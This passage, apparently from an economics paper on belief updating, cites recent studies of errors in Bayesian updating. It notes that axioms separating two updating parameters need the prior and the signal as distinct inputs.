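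More recent work studies the errors themselves. Noor and Yang cite Yang's *Overprecise Updating* (2025), Yang and Zhao's *Representativeness and Belief Updating* (2026), and Chan's *An Axiomatic Model and Test of Grether (1980) and Bayes' Rule* (2026). Any axioms that separate c from d must treat the prior and the signal as distinct inputs, so they need more structure than a list of states.
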